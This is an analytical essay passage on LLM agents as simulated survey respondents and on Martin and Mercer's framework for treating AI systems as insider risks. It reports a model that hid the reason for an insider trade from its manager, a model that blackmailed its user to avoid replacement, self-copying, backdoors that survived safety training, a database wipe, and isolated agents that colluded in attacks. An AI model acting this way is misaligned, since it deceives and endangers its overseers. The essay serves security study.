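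A more basic doubt is that the most prominent trait in the main result probably came from one line of the biographies. The authors created a second group of agents by asking GPT-4 for people with a "profession" instead of an "occupation", and got 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and only 83 different jobs. The number of adjectives with identical answers rose from 7 to 44, and the honesty factor disappeared. The authors trace this to the biographies, in which GPT-4 had given the characters mild faults such as "bad time management". In the census group it had given them worse ones, such as a pet carer's "manipulative side", and dishonesty was the largest factor.

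The agents were at least consistent. Their scores from the adjectives had an average correlation of 0.77, ignoring the signs, with their answers to the 100-question HEXACO test. When other models played the same characters in that test, the average was 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.71 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but only 0.22 for the much smaller Llama 3.2. Capable models evidently draw similar conclusions from the same biography, but that doesn't make the conclusions true of people, since models trained on similar text can share stereotypes. The authors noticed that software engineers came out as introverts and that health workers often didn't mention Covid-19. They conclude that agents produce "statistically plausible but ultimately shallow" versions of human personality stereotypes, and that tests designed for people are unsuitable for language models.

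### Newer models as survey respondents

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may do better. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models against a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. The models received profiles of real respondents and filled in the same questionnaire. On a scale of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81, while the same people's real answers scored 0.89. A simple statistical method that copied patterns in other employees' answers, without using a language model, scored 0.82.

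The models had weaknesses similar to those in Mercer's study. They usually got the direction of a relationship right, but their answers were too coherent and used too little of the scale. They also produced statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them real people's answers eliminated these differences. Unlike in Mercer's study, changing the gender in a profile barely affected the answers, but these questions were about work, while Mercer's agents had trouble with words such as "ladylike".

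How much this matters depends on the use. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that a pilot study may need to get only the direction of an effect right, whereas replacing a human sample requires everything to be right. Synthetic test data like the Willowbrook data needs even less accuracy if it only has to look plausible. Some researchers are more hopeful about simulating particular individuals. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) presents agents that simulate the attitudes of more than 1,000 real people as a way for social scientists to test theories and interventions.

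Pollsters are more sceptical. Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, and says studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments for Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer, and reported them in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not improve accuracy. Simulated respondents seem to be inaccurate on questions that nobody has yet asked real people, which is where they would be most useful.

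## Why does Mercer want AI systems treated as possible insiders?

Mercer and Paul Martin argue that an organisation that gives an AI system access to data, money or equipment is trusting it, and that the system could betray that trust as an employee can. They want organisations to vet and supervise AI systems using ideas from personnel security, the practice of reducing the risk from people with trusted access. Mercer's work on malware concerned a different risk, that of outsiders using AI to attack.

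The argument appeared in three versions in 2025. RUSI published a short commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, in January. The longer preprint followed in spring and the journal article in October. The core argument stayed the same, but the evidence grew and the authors became more reluctant to say that AI models scheme.

Much of the framework is Martin's. According to his RUSI profile, Paul Martin has served as Director of Security for the UK Parliament and published a book, *Insider Risk and Personnel Security*, in 2024. The definition of an insider, the test of trustworthiness, the main variables for describing insiders and the model of defence all come from that book, which had also outlined the idea of an AI insider. Martin and Mercer do not say who contributed what to their joint papers, but the material on language models is closer to Mercer's field.

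### From "person" to "entity"

In the journal article, Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by acting in ways that could cause harm. They write that the same definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Insiders are more dangerous than outsiders because they have legitimate access, know the organisation's defences and may have authority over other people. An AI insider could also have unusually wide access, since organisations adopt AI partly to process more data than people can.

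This definition is narrower than the one used by the UK's National Protective Security Authority, the successor to the agency Martin led. Martin and Mercer point out in the preprint that the authority changed its definition in 2023 to cover anyone who has or has had authorised access or knowledge. That makes every employee an insider, whereas Martin and Mercer's definition covers only the few who betray trust and would exclude most AI systems.

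Martin and Mercer wrote in early 2025 that hardly anyone was thinking about AI insiders. People clearly are now. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers in which insider risk from AI agents "showed up" at 95% of companies. But Trellix, which ran the survey, sells security products, and a company may count its agents as insiders only because they have access.

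To judge whether someone deserves trust, Martin and Mercer use four dimensions:

- benign intentions, or meaning well towards you or your organisation
- integrity, or behaving ethically towards others
- competence, or being able to do what is expected
- consistency, or reliably doing what one has promised.

They think the last three carry over reasonably well to AI, but that benign intentions are harder to apply. This is a significant weakness, because a good spy is competent and consistent, may seem honest for years, and differs from a loyal colleague in intentions. They recognise a related danger in AI systems that are nearly always right, since users may stop checking them and miss one very damaging falsehood.

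### How do insiders differ?

In the journal article, Martin and Mercer then describe insiders, human or artificial, using five main variables and three additional ones. Their preprint also listed competence, meaning the skills that determine how much harm an insider can do, but they dropped it from the article's list.

One of their examples shows how the variables work. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, a language model received an insider tip about a lucrative share trade. It made the trade although it had information that the company's management disapproved of insider trading, and it consistently hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. Martin and Mercer do not classify this case themselves, so the right-hand column below applies their variables to it.

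| Variable | What it describes | The trading experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Whether the insider acts deliberately or unwittingly | Nobody told the model to break the rule, but doing so served its goal of making money |
| External influence | Whether an outside party, such as a hostile state, directs the insider | No sign of any |
| Covertness | How far the insider conceals its actions | High, because the model hid its reasons |
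| Timing | Whether the tendency to do harm arose before or after joining | Unclear |
| Access | What the insider can legitimately reach | The ability to trade, with no need for more |
| Vulnerability | Which weaknesses make the insider easier to manipulate or subvert | Possibly pressure, which the experimenters mention in their title |
| Physicality | Whether the insider can act on physical objects | Irrelevant to a share trade |
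| Accountability | Whether anyone can hold the insider responsible | Unclear, though a human trader could face prosecution |

It is hard to establish when the model developed a tendency to break such rules. A test before deployment might have revealed a tendency that came from training, but only monitoring would catch one that arose later. Martin and Mercer suggest several ways a sound system could start to misbehave in use. New data might change its behaviour, an attacker might slip it harmful instructions, or well-meaning developers might gradually alter its prompts until it no longer behaves as intended, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". A hostile state could also arrange for an organisation to acquire a system that was compromised from the start.

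Access can also grow over time. Employees often keep old permissions when they move to a new role, a problem known as privilege creep. An AI system might gain permissions by telling a manager that it needs them to do its work.

### Vetting and supervising a machine

Martin and Mercer sort the defences into those that come before trust, those that follow it, and foundations that support both. Before hiring a person, an employer might check identity, qualifications and criminal record. These checks don't apply directly to AI, but they look for equivalents. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, is a kind of CV. Evaluations of honesty and reasoning show something of a model's character and ability, and its country of origin and training data are a little like a person's background. Martin and Mercer imagine a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute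 keeping records of wrongdoing by AI systems, which would serve as a criminal record.

In the preprint, they also list psychometric tests among the checks for AI. Mercer's HEXACO study, published between the preprint and the article, concluded that tests designed for people are unsuitable for language models. In the article, Martin and Mercer call existing results on AI personality "patchy", but still think researchers might find traits that predict bad behaviour.

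The analogy works better once the system is in use. The preprint gives AI equivalents for ten of the eleven measures for supervising trusted people, including access controls, automated monitoring, channels for reporting concerns, and sanctions. Sanctions for an AI system could mean decommissioning it. All twelve foundations, such as governance, leadership and security culture, also have equivalents. Deterrence needs more adjustment. Martin and Mercer would aim it at people who might try to recruit or manipulate an AI insider, not at the system.

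The exit procedure for departing staff is the only supervisory measure without a counterpart for AI systems. Martin and Mercer thought it less plausible that an AI system could go on causing harm after its removal. That now looks too confident, because in later experiments models tried to copy themselves to other computers.

The authors' main recommendation is that personnel security practitioners and AI experts should work together, because each group knows little about the other's subject. They also ask for:

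- more research on insider risk, using the methods of psychology and behavioural science
- AI systems that are open and transparent, with carefully selected training data
- better tests of whether a system follows instructions and resists subversion
- models from different vendors to check one another's outputs, much as colleagues might notice that someone is behaving oddly
- "extreme caution" before anyone deploys a fully autonomous system.

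In the preprint, they wanted the results of such tests withheld from the public so that bad actors could not game them. The article omits this advice, which would have been awkward to combine with the call for openness.

Governments have since given similar advice. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) presents joint guidance on the risks of agentic AI, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice in August 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports the centre's concern that agents could act beyond their intended remit.

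### Is the risk "here, now"?

Martin and Mercer ended the January commentary by saying that the risk was "here, now, and overwhelmingly likely to grow". Their only real-life example was a robot in Shanghai that persuaded twelve other robots to leave their posts. The preprint added three experiments: the insider trade, a study in which language models played blackjack unfairly, and one in which researchers trained models to behave maliciously and found that later safety training did not remove the behaviour. These experiments show what a model can do under particular conditions, but not how often a deployed system would do it.

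The authors reply that few cases had come to light because nobody was searching for AI insiders. They add that capable insiders hide, and that organisations often mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that there is no risk. Both points are fair, but they would sound just as convincing if there were no AI insiders. Their definition of security risk, as the harm that is likely to arise if no one takes further action, offers a better defence. A building can be a fire risk before it has burned. By this definition, the risk could have been present in January 2025 without a single incident, although the experiments give little idea of its size.

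They also warn that technology companies fund much of the research on AI safety, and compare this to tobacco companies funding research on smoking. Some of their own evidence comes from Anthropic, but the warning applies less to it because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its own models' faults.

By 2026 the case for taking AI insiders seriously was stronger, mostly because AI systems had much more access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military had put models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform had more than 1.3 million users. This June memorandum from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reaches much the same conclusion as Martin and Mercer. It does not cite them, so it is a sign of agreement rather than influence.

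Pistillo and colleagues also point out that most US rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on those rules may not cover AI. Martin and Mercer solved the same one-word problem in their definition. The US cyber security agency CISA later revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) links the timing to the spread of AI agents inside organisations.

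The memorandum's evidence has the same weakness as that of the earlier papers. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that bad behaviour in a controlled test may not carry over to real use, and they give only occasional examples from outside the laboratory. In one, a coding tool wiped a company's database. This was closer to an accident than a betrayal, but the US government's definition of an insider threat includes unwitting harm. Their claim that AI and human insiders pose "functionally indistinguishable" risks goes too far. Employers vet people one at a time, but a flaw in a model is present in every copy, so a single vetting failure could put thousands of unreliable workers in place at once.

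A much more serious case followed within weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but insiders, in Martin and Mercer's sense, to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they had compromised OpenAI first. The agents were undergoing a test rather than doing ordinary work for a customer, but they breached real systems, so AI insiders are not confined to contrived experiments.

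### Can there be an insider without intent?

Martin and Mercer use intentionality to classify AI insiders, yet they deny that language models have deceitful intent. In January they cited research finding that some models were "already capable of 'scheming'", meaning that they act deceptively in pursuit of illegitimate goals. In both later versions they write that misleading answers are not a sign of scheming, because models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They prefer to call the models "bullshitters", which neither know nor care whether their statements are true.

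They answer the apparent contradiction by arguing that intentionality means something different for a machine. They equate a model's intent with its design or instructions, but also allow for deception that a goal implicitly requires or that emerges without anyone foreseeing it. More generally, they argue that careful comparison with people can suggest useful ideas even when the causes of the behaviour are very different, as biologists found in studying other animals.

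This is enough for security purposes. Without a theory of consciousness, a guard can still notice that a system conceals what it does, and an organisation suffers the same loss whether or not the system is conscious. The denial of scheming is harder to defend, because scheming, under the January definition, is a pattern of behaviour that a system could show without being conscious.

The insider trade illustrates the problem. Martin and Mercer say that management's disapproval had "no bearing" on how the model pursued its goal, because the model did not grasp that it is better to do what management says. That could explain why the model made the trade, but not why it gave a cover story. If the disapproval had made no difference, the model would probably have reported the tip like any other reason for buying shares. It may only have been imitating the many dishonest traders in its training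 data, as Martin and Mercer's general account suggests, but even then the disapproval affected what it did.

Martin and Mercer had to revise another judgement more quickly. Their preprint said an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile solely because it was about to be decommissioned, and attributed the contrary view partly to "hype". In May 2025 the BBC reported a test in which an Anthropic model chose to blackmail its user rather than accept being replaced. The journal article omits the earlier judgement and describes the test instead. They call the test contrived and the result unsurprising, since the model had a survival-like objective and no ethical options. But they had not expected such a result a few months earlier, and an organisation that regularly replaces its AI systems should want to know about it.

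### Do AI systems keep to themselves?

In both long versions, Martin and Mercer say that AI systems interact with their users but "generally not with other AI systems". They mention an exception, ChatDev, in which a team of agents with different roles develops software. But they regard working in a team assigned by people as fundamentally different from seeking company, which humans need and current AI systems do not. This view is surprisingly cautious for Mercer, who had built a village of talking agents in 2023.

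It is out of date as a description of how organisations use AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, covers agents deployed across the boundaries between organisations. *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026) reports the company's warning that agents may work together in unexpected ways. The July incident also undermines the distinction between assigned teamwork and contact that agents seek out, because nobody had assigned those agents to a team. But they cooperated because it helped them with their tasks, not because they needed company as people do.

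Martin and Mercer's taxonomy can accommodate this with a small change. Their scale of external influence runs from self-directed insiders to insiders controlled by an outside threat actor. An agent that joins in because other agents in the same organisation have done so fits neither end well. The change would also affect their proposal that models should check one another. A checker from a different vendor is less likely to share the faults of the system it is checking, but it might come under that system's influence if the two can exchange messages.
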